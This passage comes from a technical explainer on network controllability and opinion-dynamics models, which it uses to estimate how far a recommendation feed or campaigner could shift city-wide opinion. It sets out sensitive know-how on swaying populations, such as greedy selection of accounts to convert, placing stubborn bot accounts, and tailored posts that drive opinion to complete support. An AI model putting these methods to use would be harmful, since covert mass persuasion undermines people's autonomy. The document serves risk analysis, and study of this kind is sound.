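The eigenvalues are about 0.0285 and 0.000035. The larger one corresponds to Ana and Ben moving in the same direction by similar amounts, which takes an effort of 35. The smaller one corresponds to them moving in opposite directions, which takes an effort of about 28,500.

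Lindmark and Altafini (2018), in *The role of non-normality for control energy reduction in network controllability problems*, proved that moving one person $i$ by 1 takes an effort of $1/G_{ii}$ if everyone else may end up anywhere. That is 74 for Ana and 67 for Ben, so the feed can move either of them with fairly little effort as long as it doesn't also have to control where the other ends up.

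Some researchers use the trace of $G$ (the sum of its diagonal entries) because it is easy to maximise when choosing who should receive signals. But it can be a very poor guide to the worst case. Lengthening a chain from two people to ten raises the trace only from 1.25 to 1.33, while the worst-case energy rises from 4 to 262,144. Pasqualetti and colleagues found that choosing recipients to maximise the trace often gave poor results for the hardest targets.

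The energies in these papers also depend on the size of the target change. They are usually given for a change of length 1, which in a city of a million people means moving everyone by only 0.001. Moving everyone by 0.1 is a change of length 100, which takes 10,000 times as much energy.

### Trading recipients for energy

The chain is an extreme case, since a single recipient has to steer everyone through one line of people. Pasqualetti and colleagues asked what happens in general, for networks that are stable and symmetric. Stable means that the effect of a signal dies out, as it does when people are stubborn. Symmetric means that any two people give each other the same weight. If $m$ of the $N$ people receive signals, the worst-case energy is at least

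$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho^{\,2(\lceil N/m\rceil-1)}}$$

where $\rho$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A$ and the half-brackets mean rounding up. When everyone gives the same total weight to current opinions, $\rho$ equals that weight, which was 0.6 for Ana and Ben before Ben's stubbornness changed. This gives:

| People | Recipients | Worst-case energy, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6,300 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 × 10⁴³ |
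| 1,000 | 100 | 6,300 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1.8 |

The formula assumes that a signal of 1 moves its recipient by 1. If it moved them by 0.1, every energy in the table would be 100 times as large.

With a fixed number of recipients, the energy grows exponentially as the network grows. To keep it below any given limit, the number of recipients has to grow in proportion to the population. This is a much stronger requirement than Kalman's test, which one driver can often satisfy however large the network is.

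The formula is only a lower limit, so it doesn't prove that a fixed fraction of recipients is enough, though for some networks it is. Pasqualetti and colleagues studied a ring in which people give equal weight to themselves and their two neighbours, with all weights halved so that signals die out. They divided the ring into groups of equal size and sent signals to the two people at the ends of each group. The worst-case energy stayed the same however many groups they added, but not when they chose the same number of recipients at random.

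*On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks* (Bof, Baggio and Zampieri, 2015) leaves open whether a fixed fraction of the population is always enough, but it shows that much less than that fails in common kinds of random network. If links fall at random and the network is connected, the number of recipients must grow in proportion to the population. If newcomers prefer to link to popular people, the number must grow at least about as fast as $N/\log N$, which is nearly as demanding.

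More generally, the paper finds that networks are hard to control when everyone has similar *centrality*, a measure of a person's importance in the network that also counts the importance of their contacts. In simulations where a third of the people received signals, the least central people were better recipients than the most central, but the paper doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that poorly connected people are the hardest to reach through others, so the worst case improves most when they receive signals directly. A campaigner who only cares about the average would have little reason to target them.

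#### When the fewest drivers cost the most

A small driver count can be a sign that a network is hard to control in practice. In *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015) simulated directed networks, used matching to find the smallest set of drivers for each, and then tried to calculate signals that would reach a target. They often couldn't, because the eigenvalues of the Gramian were so far apart that rounding errors on an ordinary computer left the network far from the target.

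Networks needed the fewest drivers when links pointed from less connected nodes to better connected ones about as often as the reverse. These networks were also the hardest to control in practice. Among random networks of 100 nodes with an average degree of 4, only about 10% were practically controllable at the worst balance of link directions. With an average degree of 6 or 8, almost none were. Even among the controllable networks, the energy needed for control had a fat-tailed distribution, so a few cases needed vastly more than the typical one.

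Chen and colleagues trace the problem to long chains. When there are few drivers, each has to steer more people through a longer chain of intermediaries, and the energy needed rises exponentially with the chain's length. A few extra signals in the right places can therefore greatly reduce the energy needed. If the sixth person in the chain of ten also receives a signal, nobody is more than four steps from a recipient, and the worst-case energy falls from 262,144 to 256.

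#### When everyone receives a signal

A feed optimizer is at the other end of the range, because it can send a signal to every user. *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues, 2015) compares this case with control through a single node. With one driver, the worst-case energy grows exponentially with network size, and the energies for different patterns of change in real networks span more than a hundred orders of magnitude. The worst-case energy grows more slowly than the network when every node is driven. In a power-law network with exponent 3, it grows roughly as the square root of $N$, so for a change of length 1, a population 100 times as large needs about ten times the energy in the worst case.

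In the averaging model used here, if every user gives the feed a weight of 0.1, the first term of the Gramian, $BB^\top$, has 0.01 in every diagonal position. The later terms cannot lower the eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue is at least 0.01. The worst-case energy for a change of length 1 is therefore at most 100, regardless of the number of users.

Suppose the chain of ten gets a feed of this kind. Each person gives the feed a weight of 0.1, taken from the weight on their starting opinion, so the first person, who listens to nobody else, keeps 0.9 for theirs. If the feed shows everyone complete support, the tenth person settles at almost 0.2. That is about 100 times as far as the campaigner moved them by sending a full-strength signal to the first person. The energy barrier therefore gives people very little protection from a system that already reaches everyone, although it does protect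 them from a manipulator with few points of entry.

#### Clustered networks

A population split into many small echo chambers with few links between them may be easier to steer than one large, well-mixed population. Pasqualetti and colleagues describe a method that sends signals to everyone who has a link outside their own group, plus anyone else needed to control each group separately. The signals to people with outside links cancel the influence of other groups, so the controller can steer each group as if it were alone. The energy required depends on how hard the groups are to control and how strongly they influence one another, and does not necessarily rise with the size of the whole network.

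Yan and colleagues found that community structure made little difference. When they shuffled the links of real networks while keeping each node's degree, which destroys communities, the energies followed the same pattern. The two results are compatible if groups mainly help a controller who picks recipients to match the groups. Such a controller also needs access to every boundary person, and a large platform may have very many of them.

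### Zealots and conformity

So far everyone in the network could be moved. Chen and Yong (2021), in *How zealots affect the energy cost for controlling complex social networks*, added zealots who all hold the same opinion $z$ and calculated the energy needed to bring everyone else to an opinion $c$. In every version of their model, the energy is a quadratic function of $z$. In the version where people average the opinions of those around them, and the controller has plenty of time, it is

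$$E = K(c-z)^2$$

where $K$ depends on the network and on who receives signals. If the target is 0.6, zealots at 0 make control nine times as expensive as zealots at 0.4, since 0.6² is nine times 0.2². Zealots who already hold the target opinion bring the cost to zero, because they eventually convert everyone by themselves, as in the DeGroot model.

Chen and Yong also studied a version in which influences add up instead of averaging, with stranger results. Zealots who oppose the target sometimes reduce the effort control takes, at least when only some people receive signals. Zealots who agree with the target can increase it if they influence enough people, because their combined influence pushes opinions past the target and the controller has to pull them back. This seems more like a flaw in adding up influences than a fact about persuasion, so the averaging version is probably the better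 guide for opinions.

One result from the additive version does seem plausible for a feed. When everyone received a signal and there was plenty of time, zealots made the most difference if they influenced the people with the most links. When time was short, only the number of people they influenced mattered, because opinions had no time to spread.

The same two researchers use "conformity" to mean averaging the opinions of one's neighbours. In *Energy cost study for controlling complex social networks with conformity behavior* (2021), Chen and Yong report that networks with conformity always needed less energy to control than networks without it. For 50 people and one driver, the difference was as much as 20 orders of magnitude, and it shrank as they added drivers.

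This comparison is not enough to conclude that conformist societies are that much easier to steer, because the two models differ in more than conformity. Opinions change in rounds in the model with conformity and continuously in the model without it. The comparison is also about the hardest targets, and the gap is smallest when everyone receives a signal, which is the case closest to a feed.

When people conform and aren't stubborn, the change that takes the least energy is one that moves everyone together, and its energy falls roughly as 1 divided by the number of rounds. This is because each push is squared when calculating energy, so many small pushes take less than a few large ones. If a population needs pushes that add up to 1, ten pushes of 0.1 take 0.1 in total, while a hundred pushes of 0.01 take only 0.01. Nobody drifts back between pushes, so given enough rounds, a controller can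 move the shared opinion with almost no energy. For the hardest changes, the energy needed levels off no matter how many rounds the controller uses.

The controller loses this advantage of patience when people are stubborn. If they keep returning to their starting opinions, early pushes fade before the later ones arrive, and the controller has to keep pushing just to hold the average opinion where it is.

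### Whether squared signals are the right cost for a feed

Squaring the control signal is a natural way to measure effort for a motor, because the power lost as heat rises with the square of the current. Yan and colleagues say that energy can also represent the effort of controlling a social system. This is hard to justify for a feed, because showing a post that fully supports the congestion charge takes no more electricity than showing a lukewarm one.

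The zero point is also wrong. A signal of 0 on the 0-to-1 scale means complete opposition, so a feed that showed every user only attacks on the charge would have an energy of zero. It would make more sense to measure from what the feed would have shown anyway.

A bigger problem is that real posts have a limited range of stances, but under the energy measure, going beyond that range only takes more energy. In the chain of ten, the lowest-energy way to raise the average by 0.2 has an energy of only 3. The signal starts very weak and doubles each round until it reaches 1.5, which is more favourable than complete support. Holding the signal at 1 for ten rounds has practically the same effect on the average but has an energy of 10. The energy measure therefore ranks a plan that no feed could carry out above one that a feed could.

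Attention is also limited, and the limit applies to each person separately. Suppose Ana reads 100 posts a day and five of them are about the charge. To show her ten, the feed has to drop five others, and it can never show her more than 100. It also can't transfer Ben's unused attention to Ana. A controller with an energy budget of 100 could send one signal of 10 to Ana or a signal of 1 to each of 100 people, but a feed can do only the second.

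Users can also leave, which immediately ends the feed's direct influence on them. Suppose a feed showing only complete support would raise the opinions of those who stay by 0.15, but a quarter of users would quit. If we ignore what users say to one another, the average over everyone rises by about 0.11. A feed with a stance of 0.8 that kept everyone would raise it by 0.12. The milder feed has the larger effect here, so the result depends on the point at which users quit as well as the size of the signal.

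A squared measure of effort is reasonable in one case. Suppose a company's usual ranking gets as much engagement as possible, and someone at the company wants to tilt it towards the charge. If engagement changes smoothly as the ranking is tilted, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the tilt, at least near the usual ranking. Small tilts would then lose almost no engagement and larger ones disproportionately more, so energy measured from the usual ranking would be a fair approximation. This wouldn't apply to a feed that favours the charge because posts in favour draw more comments. That feed already gets as much engagement as possible, so the company loses none by influencing opinion.

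Calculating which opinions a feed can reach with stances between 0 and 1, as Sprenger and colleagues do, is therefore better than using an energy budget. In the chain, however much energy it uses, a signal to the first person can only move the average opinion to values between 0 and about 0.2, and the tenth person's opinion to values between 0 and about 0.002.

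## Working out how far the average opinion moves

The range of averages that a feed can reach depends on where opinions settle. Solving the Friedkin-Johnsen equation for these settled opinions, $x$, gives

$$x = (I-A)^{-1}(\Theta s + Bu), \qquad A = (I-\Theta-B)\,W$$

$\Theta$ contains each person's stubbornness, $B$ contains each person's feed weight, $s$ contains the starting opinions, and $u$ contains the stances the feed shows. Wang and colleagues give the version without a feed, in which every settled opinion is a weighted average of starting opinions. With a feed, the average also includes the stances in $u$.

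Tracing a resident's opinion back to a source gives the same result without inverting a matrix. With probability θ the trace ends at the resident's own starting opinion, and with probability β it ends at the feed. Otherwise it moves to someone the resident listens to, chosen in proportion to the weights in $W$, and the process repeats from there. The resident's settled opinion is the average of the opinions at which all such traces end. *Opinion maximization in social networks* (Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas, 2013) uses such traces in its proofs.

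Traces are also practical for large networks. *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average opinion by sampling traces, and the number of samples required depends on the desired accuracy rather than the size of the population. If 3,000 of 10,000 traces ended at the feed, the feed's share of the average would be 30%, give or take about one percentage point.

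### The same feed share in every network

Suppose θ and β are the same for everyone. Wherever a trace has got to, its chance of ending at the feed on that step is β and its chance of ending at a starting opinion is θ. Of all the traces that end, a fraction

$$\frac{\beta}{\theta+\beta}$$

therefore end at the feed. This is the feed share, and nothing in the argument depends on who listens to whom. It is the same in a star, a chain or a city of a million people.

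If the feed shows everyone the same stance, each person's opinion settles at the feed share times that stance, plus the remaining share times an average of starting opinions whose weights depend on the network. With θ = 0.2 and β = 0.02, the feed share is 0.02/0.22, or 9%. If starting opinions on the congestion charge average 0.45, and influential residents hold typical views, a feed showing complete support raises the average to 0.50.

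Few feeds would go from showing nothing on an issue to showing only one side. When a feed changes its stance and people keep giving it the same weight, the average opinion moves by the feed share times the change in stance. Tilting the posts from an average stance of 0.5 to 0.6 would move the city's average opinion by only 0.009.

These figures depend heavily on stubbornness. In the table, β stays at 0.02, everyone starts with an opinion of 0, and the feed shows everyone a stance of 1.

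| Stubbornness θ | Feed share | Average after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Rounds to get halfway to the settled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9% | 0.083 | 0.091 | about 3 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 0.168 | 0.492 | about 17 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.183 | 0.867 | about 34 |

The lower two rows are nearly the same after ten rounds, so they would be hard to distinguish in a short experiment, although the feed eventually accounts for half of people's opinions in one and all of them in the other. The estimate is also very sensitive to θ when θ is close to β. If all we know is that θ lies between 0.01 and 0.05, the feed share could be anything from 29% to 67%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on measured values of stubbornness, which a later section covers.

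### Why the feed wins completely at zero stubbornness

At θ = 0 we are back to the DeGroot model, in which opinions always end up at the stance of a feed with a fixed message, because the model assumes that they have no other source. At β = 0.0001, opinions take about 6,900 rounds to get halfway to that stance. If a round is a day, that is 19 years, during which the feed would have to keep the same message and nothing else could happen to change anyone's mind.

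The problem remains even if people become harder to persuade. In *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*, Hunter and Zaman (2018) study users who give less weight to each new post over time and have no starting opinion pulling them back. They prove that expected opinions still settle at values that depend only on the network and the zealots, provided the weights don't shrink too quickly.

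One of the paper's examples is a person whose opinion is the plain average of every post they have seen. Suppose everyone is like this and starts with an opinion of 0, and 2% of the posts come from a feed with a stance of 1. The average opinion eventually approaches 1, but it takes about 600 trillion posts per person to reach 0.5. At 100 posts a day, that is around 17 billion years. An equilibrium that far off is useless for judging risk, and calculating the shift after a fixed number of rounds would be far more informative.

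Having even a few zealots on the other side also prevents complete control. If a tenth of the population are zealots with opinion 0 and everyone listens equally to everyone, ordinary residents with the same θ = 0 and β = 0.02 settle at 0.17 instead of 1.

### When the network matters

Real people differ in stubbornness and in how much they rely on the feed. A trace that ends at person $i$ ends at the feed with probability $\beta_i/(\theta_i+\beta_i)$, so the feed's share of the average opinion is

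$$\sum_i q_i\,\frac{\beta_i}{\theta_i+\beta_i}$$

where $q_i$ is the fraction of traces that end at person $i$, whether in that person's starting opinion or in their feed. The fractions $q_i$ add up to 1, and they are the only place where the network enters.

If everyone's individual ratio lies between 5% and 20%, so does the feed's share of the average, however the population is connected. In a well-mixed population, where everyone listens equally to everyone, the feed's share depends only on the average θ and the average β. For example, if a tenth of the city doesn't use the app, the average β falls from 0.02 to 0.018 and the feed's share falls from 9.1% to 8.3%.

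The network matters most when a feed or a campaigner reaches only a few people. In the star network, Hana listens equally to Ivo, Jo and Kim, who listen only to her. All four have a stubbornness of 0.2 and a starting opinion of 0, and one of them gives a weight of 0.2 to a feed with a stance of 1.

If the feed reaches Hana, she settles at 0.2 + 0.6 × the others' opinion, and the others settle at 0.8 × hers. Solving these two equations gives 0.385 for Hana and 0.308 for each of the others, so the average rises by 0.33. If the feed reaches Ivo instead, he settles at 0.277, Hana at 0.129, and Jo and Kim at 0.103 each, so the average rises by only 0.15.

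| Who receives the feed | Rise in the average |
|---|---|
| Ivo | 0.15 |
| Ivo and Jo | 0.27 |
| Hana | 0.33 |
| Ivo, Jo and Kim | 0.37 |
| Hana and Ivo | 0.39 |
| Everyone | 0.50 |

Choosing people by the driver count gives the opposite result, since it always picks two of the outer people and never Hana. But reaching those two moves the average less than reaching Hana alone, because the effect on the average depends on how much of the population's opinion passes through the person reached. In a star with 1,000 outer people, reaching the hub would move the average by 0.31, while reaching one outer person would move it by about 0.0006.

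#### Whether hubs always have more influence

Hana's advantage depends partly on the assumption that she is as stubborn as everyone else. Gionis and colleagues use a version of the model in which each person gives a weight of 1 to their starting opinion and, in the simplest case, 1 to each contact. Someone with three contacts then has a stubbornness of 1/4, and someone with one contact has 1/2. They prove that if all ties are mutual, the average settled opinion equals the average starting opinion, whatever the network looks like.

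In the star, each person's starting opinion then has a weight of 25% in the average. When all four people have a stubbornness of 0.2, the starting opinion of Hana, the hub, has a weight of 47%. So a change in a hub's starting opinion moves the average more than the same change in anyone else's only if well-connected people aren't correspondingly easier to sway.

Turning someone into a zealot differs from changing their starting opinion, because a zealot also stops listening to others. In the version with equal weights and starting opinions of 0, making Hana a zealot at 1 raises the average to 0.63, while making Ivo one raises it to 0.42. Being a hub gives Hana more influence as a zealot, although it didn't affect the weight of her starting opinion.

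### How well a campaigner can choose whom to reach

Gionis and colleagues ask which $k$ people a campaign should convert into zealots at 1 to raise the average most. They prove that finding the best group is NP-hard. A simple method called greedy choice still does well. It picks the person who raises the average most, then the person who adds most to that, and so on.

Greedy choice works because the average is *submodular*, which means that adding a person to a group raises the average by no more than adding them to a smaller group contained in it. In the star, if the feed reaches only Ivo, the average rises by 0.15. If the feed already reaches Hana, adding Ivo raises the average by only 0.07, because some of the traces that would have ended at Ivo's feed now end at Hana's.

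Suppose a campaign can pick ten people. The best possible ten would close the whole gap between the current average and the best achievable one. Since people add less in combination than separately, at least one of the ten must close at least a tenth of the gap alone. The greedy pick closes at least as much, so each step leaves at most 90% of the remaining gap. Ten steps leave at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original gap. For any number of picks, greedy choice achieves at least $1-1/e$ of the best possible rise, or about 63%.

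The same guarantee helps in judging the risk, because it gives an upper bound on what a cleverer opponent could achieve. If choosing 100 people greedily raises the average opinion by 0.05 in a model of the network, no other choice of 100 people could raise it by more than 0.08 in that model.

In experiments on small networks, including a karate club with 34 members, greedy choice tended to start with people who had many contacts and low starting opinions. Picking the best-connected people did almost as well. In two networks of researchers, with about 45,000 and 636,000 people, picking those with the lowest opinions did very poorly, because winning over a hardened opponent does little to move the average if few people listen to them.

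*Opinion Optimization in Directed Social Networks* (2023) considers a simpler problem, in which the campaign changes people's starting opinions without making them zealots. The average opinion is a weighted sum of starting opinions, so the campaign does best by ranking people by their weight multiplied by how far their starting opinion can move, and choosing those at the top. The method handles networks of more than twenty million people.

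#### No such guarantee for the majority

The median opinion isn't submodular. In *Countering Election Sway*, Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2025) study how to raise the median by changing the stubbornness of a limited number of people. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result.

One of their examples shows how greedy choice can fail. A group of people with starting opinions of 0 listen only to one person, whose starting opinion is 0.5 and who has no stubbornness. Making that person fully stubborn pulls the group's opinions up, so the median may rise a lot. But nobody in the group can get past 0.5, so this wins no votes.

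Majorities can still be easy to flip in practice. In most of the real networks studied, which had between 34 and 7,106 people, changing a small percentage of people was enough. One reason is that the median was often far from the average. Among users discussing protests in Baltimore, for instance, the average was 0.51 and the median 0.85. A poor result from one search method doesn't show that a majority is hard to flip.

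### Placing stubborn accounts on Twitter

Hunter and Zaman tested placement on real follower networks. They collected tweets about Brexit from 104,755 users and about the Gilets Jaunes, the French protest movement, from 40,456. They used a neural network to score each tweet from 0 for opposition to 1 for support, and treated users whose tweets averaged below 0.1 or above 0.9 as zealots. About a fifth of the Brexit users and a twentieth of the Gilets Jaunes users met this definition.

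They then added one zealot with an opinion of 1 that posted at the average rate. With 100 followers chosen by a greedy algorithm, it pushed 1,197 users past an opinion of 0.5 in the Brexit network and 403 in the Gilets Jaunes network, or about twelve and four users per follower, respectively.

These effects are small, at 1.5% and 1.0% of the users who weren't already zealots, but they could still decide a close vote. Hunter and Zaman suspect that the effects differed between the networks because of how many people were left to convert. Only 7% of the non-zealots in the Brexit network started above 0.5, compared with 74% in the Gilets Jaunes network.

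Choosing users greedily beat choosing those with the most followers, and choosing the most frequent posters did worst. A better shortcut than either was to rank users by how much the average opinion would change if each became a zealot and switched from 0 to 1. This measure accounts for both a user's activity and their reach.

The numbers probably overstate what one account could do. Ordinary users in the model have no starting opinions to return to, so only other zealots resist the new account. The simulation also assumes that all 100 targets agree to follow the account and keep reading it, and it gives only the settled opinions, not how long they take to settle. A feed optimizer, however, doesn't need to recruit followers.

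### When zealots compete

A campaign usually faces an opponent. *Opinion control in complex networks* (Masuda, 2015) models two zealots with opposite opinions who compete for voters, each of whom repeatedly copies someone they listen to. Each voter holds one of two opinions at any time, but the probability of holding either one follows an averaging rule, so the results carry over to the models used here.

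In a well-mixed population, if one side has strength $a$ and the other $b$, the first side's share settles at $a/(a+b)$. The feed's share has the same form, with stubbornness in place of the opponent's strength. Starting opinions limit a feed much as a rival campaign would, except that they pull each person towards a different opinion.

Position can give one of two equally strong zealots an advantage. In a very large star, suppose both zealots have strength 1, the same as an ordinary link, and the opponent controls one outer person. Controlling a different outer person gives a share of 1/2, while controlling the hub gives 2/3.

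Masuda also let each side control ten people in four larger networks. The opponent's ten were chosen at random. The other side used either the ten people with the most links or ten found by a search that kept swapping people as long as the share improved.

| Network | People | Share with the most-linked ten | Share with the optimised ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated power-law network | 200 | 0.574 | 0.576 |
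| Co-authors in network science | 379 | 0.580 | 0.599 |
| University email | 1,133 | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| Students' online network | 1,294 | 0.678 | 0.896 |

The search barely improved on picking hubs in the first three networks, where links run both ways, but did much better in the students' network, where links have a direction. When links have a direction, someone with few followers may have more influence than someone with many, if those few are the people everyone else listens to and the many influence nobody. Follower counts on a platform such as X could therefore be a poor measure of influence.

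Ten of the 1,294 students, less than 1%, were enough to reach a share of 0.896. This is better evidence that people's positions matter in directed networks than that a tiny group could win over nine-tenths of a real population, because voters in this model have no starting opinions, and the opponent picked people at random and never responded.

### Changing stubbornness instead of opinions

A manipulator could also leave starting opinions alone and change how firmly people hold them. Without a feed, Ana and Ben, who start at 0.20 and 0.60, average 0.40 when both have a stubbornness of 0.3. If Ana's stubbornness falls to 0.1 and Ben's rises to 0.5, the average becomes

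$$\frac{0.1\times0.20+0.5\times0.60}{0.1+0.5} = 0.53$$

Neither has a new starting opinion, yet the average has crossed the halfway line.

Abebe, Chan and colleagues study this on a large scale in *Opinion Dynamics Optimization by Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion via Non-Convex Local Search*. If stubbornness can take any value from 0 to 1, the average rises most when the person with the most favourable opinion is fully stubborn and everyone else is fully compliant. In a network where influence can pass from anyone to anyone, the whole population then adopts that person's opinion, just as it adopts the feed's opinion when θ = 0.

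The problem is more realistic when stubbornness can vary only within a range. Raising a person's stubbornness helps when their starting opinion is more favourable than the opinions they hear. Abebe and colleagues prove that a search that changes one person's stubbornness at a time, until no change brings an improvement, finds the best solution and changes each person at most once. Their program solved the problem for networks of up to about 65 million people. The problem becomes NP-hard when the manipulator can change only a limited number of people.

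These results show how sensitive the average opinion is to people's stubbornness, but not that anyone can adjust that stubbornness at will. Abebe and colleagues cite psychological research in which particular framings, such as appeals to authority, made people easier to persuade, but that is far less control than setting a chosen level for each of millions of people.

The extreme plan of giving one person all the influence is also fragile, because the average then depends entirely on that person's opinion. *Robust Opinion Maximization* (Theologis, Terzi and colleagues, 2026) examines what a manipulator should do when starting opinions are uncertain. Suppose ten people seem to hold an opinion of 1, but one of them may actually be at 0. Giving all the influence to one person could produce an average of 0, while spreading it equally over the ten guarantees at least 0.9. Uncertainty alone may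 therefore not protect a population in which many people already hold the manipulator's view.

Theologis and colleagues also prove that in any network where influence can pass from anyone to anyone, every possible division of influence can be produced by some set of stubbornness values. So a map of who follows whom is not enough to identify the people whose opinions count most. In the star, Hana's starting opinion has a weight of 47% when everyone's stubbornness is 0.2, but no weight if hers is 0, because she then only passes on what the others think.

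### Which patterns of stubbornness protect a population

If a person becomes more stubborn and gives correspondingly less weight to other people, the feed's share of the average never increases. How much the share falls depends on the person's position in the network. In the table below, all four people in the star give the feed a weight of 0.1, and their average stubbornness is always 0.2.

| Stubbornness | Feed share of the average |
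|---|---|
| 0.2 for everyone | 33% |
| 0.5 for Hana, 0.1 for the others | 25% |
| 0.5 for Ivo, 0.1 for the others | 36% |

The same stubborn person protects the group much better as the hub. Hana's starting opinion reaches everyone, whereas Ivo's has to pass through a hub who is easy to sway.

Zealots make the difference larger. When stubbornness and feed weight are both 0.2 for everyone, the feed's share is 50%. That share falls to 30% if Ivo becomes a zealot and to 15% if Hana does. But with Hana as the zealot, Ivo, Jo and Kim each give a weight of 0.6 to her opinion. They are well protected from the feed but depend heavily on her, which is no improvement if she is wrong or if someone has paid her.

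*Effects of Stubbornness on Opinion Dynamics* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this trade-off for networks with mutual ties. When one person becomes more stubborn, that person's starting opinion counts for more in everyone's settled opinion, every other starting opinion counts for less, and opinions settle faster. Even without a feed, uneven stubbornness can raise or lower the average opinion, depending on which side the stubborn people are on.

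Stubborn people protect others from the feed only if others listen to them. For example, half the residents of a city might have a stubbornness of 0.4 and half none, with β = 0.02 for all. If everyone listens equally to everyone, the feed share is 9%, the same as if they all had a stubbornness of 0.2. If each half listens only to itself, the feed share is 5% in the stubborn half and 100% in the other, or 52% overall. Average stubbornness is 0.2 in both cases, so it is a poor guide to the feed share when the population is divided.

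A little contact between the halves restores most of the protection. If a tenth of the weight residents place on other people goes to the other half, the feed's share of the compliant half falls from 100% to 23%, and its overall share falls to 15%. In this model, echo chambers are dangerous when they separate easily swayed people from everyone with firm views.

Contact of this kind also makes outcomes easier to predict. Wang, Xing and Johansson (2024), in *On final opinions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model over random graphs*, study large random networks in which some people are partly stubborn and others not at all. If the stubborn people are well connected to the rest, settled opinions come close to those calculated from the probabilities of links, so one can estimate them without knowing exactly who is linked to whom. In their simulations, the accuracy of these estimates depended strongly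 on how likely links were between the two groups.

Uneven reliance on the feed can matter as much as uneven stubbornness. Suppose everyone in the star has a stubbornness of 0.2, one person gives the feed a weight of 0.2 and the others give it 0.05. The feed's share of the average is 28% if the heavy user is Ivo and 38% if it is Hana. A population is more exposed when the people others listen to are the ones who rely most on the feed.

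## Checking for thresholds and tipping points

In an averaging model, the shift in opinion is proportional to the tilt in the posts. If a certain tilt raises average support for the congestion charge by 0.02, a tilt twice as large raises it by 0.04, and once the tilt ends, opinions drift back to where they were. In some other models of opinion, a strong tilt can move people less than a weak one, a tilt can do almost nothing until it passes a threshold, or a temporary tilt can change opinions permanently.

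### When people ignore views far from their own

In *bounded confidence* models, people ignore opinions that are too far from their own. Suppose Ana, whose opinion starts at 0.20, ignores any post more than 0.3 away from her current opinion. Her stubbornness is 0.3 and her feed weight is 0.1. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that she talks to nobody and gives the remaining weight, plus the weight of any post she ignores, to her current opinion.

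| What the feed shows Ana | Where she settles |
|---|---|
| Complete support, if she listens to everything | 0.40 |
| Complete support, if she ignores distant posts | 0.20 |
| Posts always 0.3 above her current opinion | 0.30 |

The gradual feed moves her further than the blunt one, but only half as far as the averaging model predicts. She stops at 0.30 because the pull of her starting opinion there (0.3 × 0.1) cancels the pull of the posts (0.1 × 0.3). Without stubbornness, she would move by 0.03 a round under the gradual feed, and after 17 rounds she would accept even posts expressing complete support.

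Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026) study a smoother version in *On personal recommendations in social networks*. A post's influence fades gradually as its distance from the reader's opinion grows, and people also average their contacts' opinions. The paper uses a scale from −1 to 1, which I convert to the scale from 0 to 1.

In one of the paper's settings, a feed that shows everyone posts with a stance of 0.75 brings the whole population to 0.75, wherever it starts. If the stance of the posts is above about 0.89, the population can also settle at a second stable opinion, far from that stance. Solving the model for a stance of 0.95 shows that a population that starts in agreement above about 0.77 moves up to 0.95, but one that starts in agreement below that ends at about 0.53. Stronger posts can therefore backfire, since a population that agrees at 0.70 would rise to 0.75 with posts at 0.75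 but fall to about 0.53 with posts at 0.95.

The fall is less convincing than the failure to persuade, because in this model a rejected post pulls people towards the midpoint of the scale, whereas the post Ana rejected left her opinion unchanged. Strong posts would therefore also move a completely hostile population up to 0.53, even though it rejects nearly all of their content.

Posts tailored to each person avoid the problem. The best post is somewhat more favourable than the reader's current opinion. For example, someone at 0.50 would see a stance of 0.68, and someone at 0.75 would see 0.84. Grünter and colleagues prove that showing these posts leads to complete support from any starting point, and that no other choice of posts gets closer in a given number of rounds. The feed needs data on each user's opinion but not on the links between users. If people's tolerance is unknown, the feed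 can use the narrowest plausible value, which is slower but still works.

Complete success depends on the absence of starting opinions, as it did in the DeGroot model. Ana's 0.30 is a better guide to how far gradual posts could move stubborn people. But under bounded confidence, setting every post to 0 and then to 1 no longer gives the limits of a feed's range, because the most extreme posts may not move people furthest.

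### Voter models

In voter models, such as the one Masuda used to study competing zealots, people copy one another's opinions, and expected support follows an averaging rule. Support stops responding proportionally when people find one opinion easier to adopt or when they choose whom to listen to.

Tunstall (2024), in *How Social Network Structure Impacts the Ability of Zealots to Promote Weak Opinions*, gives zealots an opinion that others are less likely to copy. If people are $F$ times as likely to copy it as the rival opinion, and zealots make up a fraction $z$ of a large, well-mixed population, the share who end up holding it is

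$$\min\left(\frac{z}{1-F},\,1\right)$$

With 5% zealots, the share is 25% when $F$ is 0.8, 50% when it is 0.9 and 100% when it is 0.95. Making posts slightly more persuasive can therefore raise the share as much as doubling the number of zealots. The formula assumes that the rival opinion has almost no zealots of its own, which is rarely true in politics.

Some published thresholds are not tipping points. In *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays*, Singh, Moharir and Saharsrabudhe (2026) prove that a bot raises everyone's support only if its own bias exceeds a certain value, whatever the network. That value is where the population would have settled without the bot. As in any averaging model, a bot at 0.6 raises a population at 0.5, lowers one at 0.7, and has little effect on one close to 0.6.

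#### Echo chambers and a nudge

In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation*, Perra and Rocha (2018) simulated 100,000 users choosing between two opinions. Each user saw 20 posts at a time and adopted an opinion with a probability equal to its share of those posts. The platform then replaced 10% of the posts with ones favouring a chosen opinion. Starting from 20% support, that opinion usually gained a majority within 150 steps, and by step 500 almost everyone held it.

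In a model without starting opinions, a constant message always wins eventually, so this may not be a true tipping point. Without any nudge, a filter that prioritizes posts people already agree with cut a 20% minority to between 6% and 9%. When the platform replaced one post in 20, the message took over more slowly with this filter than with random or recent posts. The delay was greatest in networks with tight clusters or only local links, where echo chambers formed and shielded their members.

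When the platform replaced at least 15% of posts, the time to a complete takeover hardly depended on the percentage or on the initial split, unless the feed showed the oldest posts first. In this model, echo chambers therefore delayed a takeover when the platform replaced few posts but gave little protection when it replaced more.

#### When people change whom they follow

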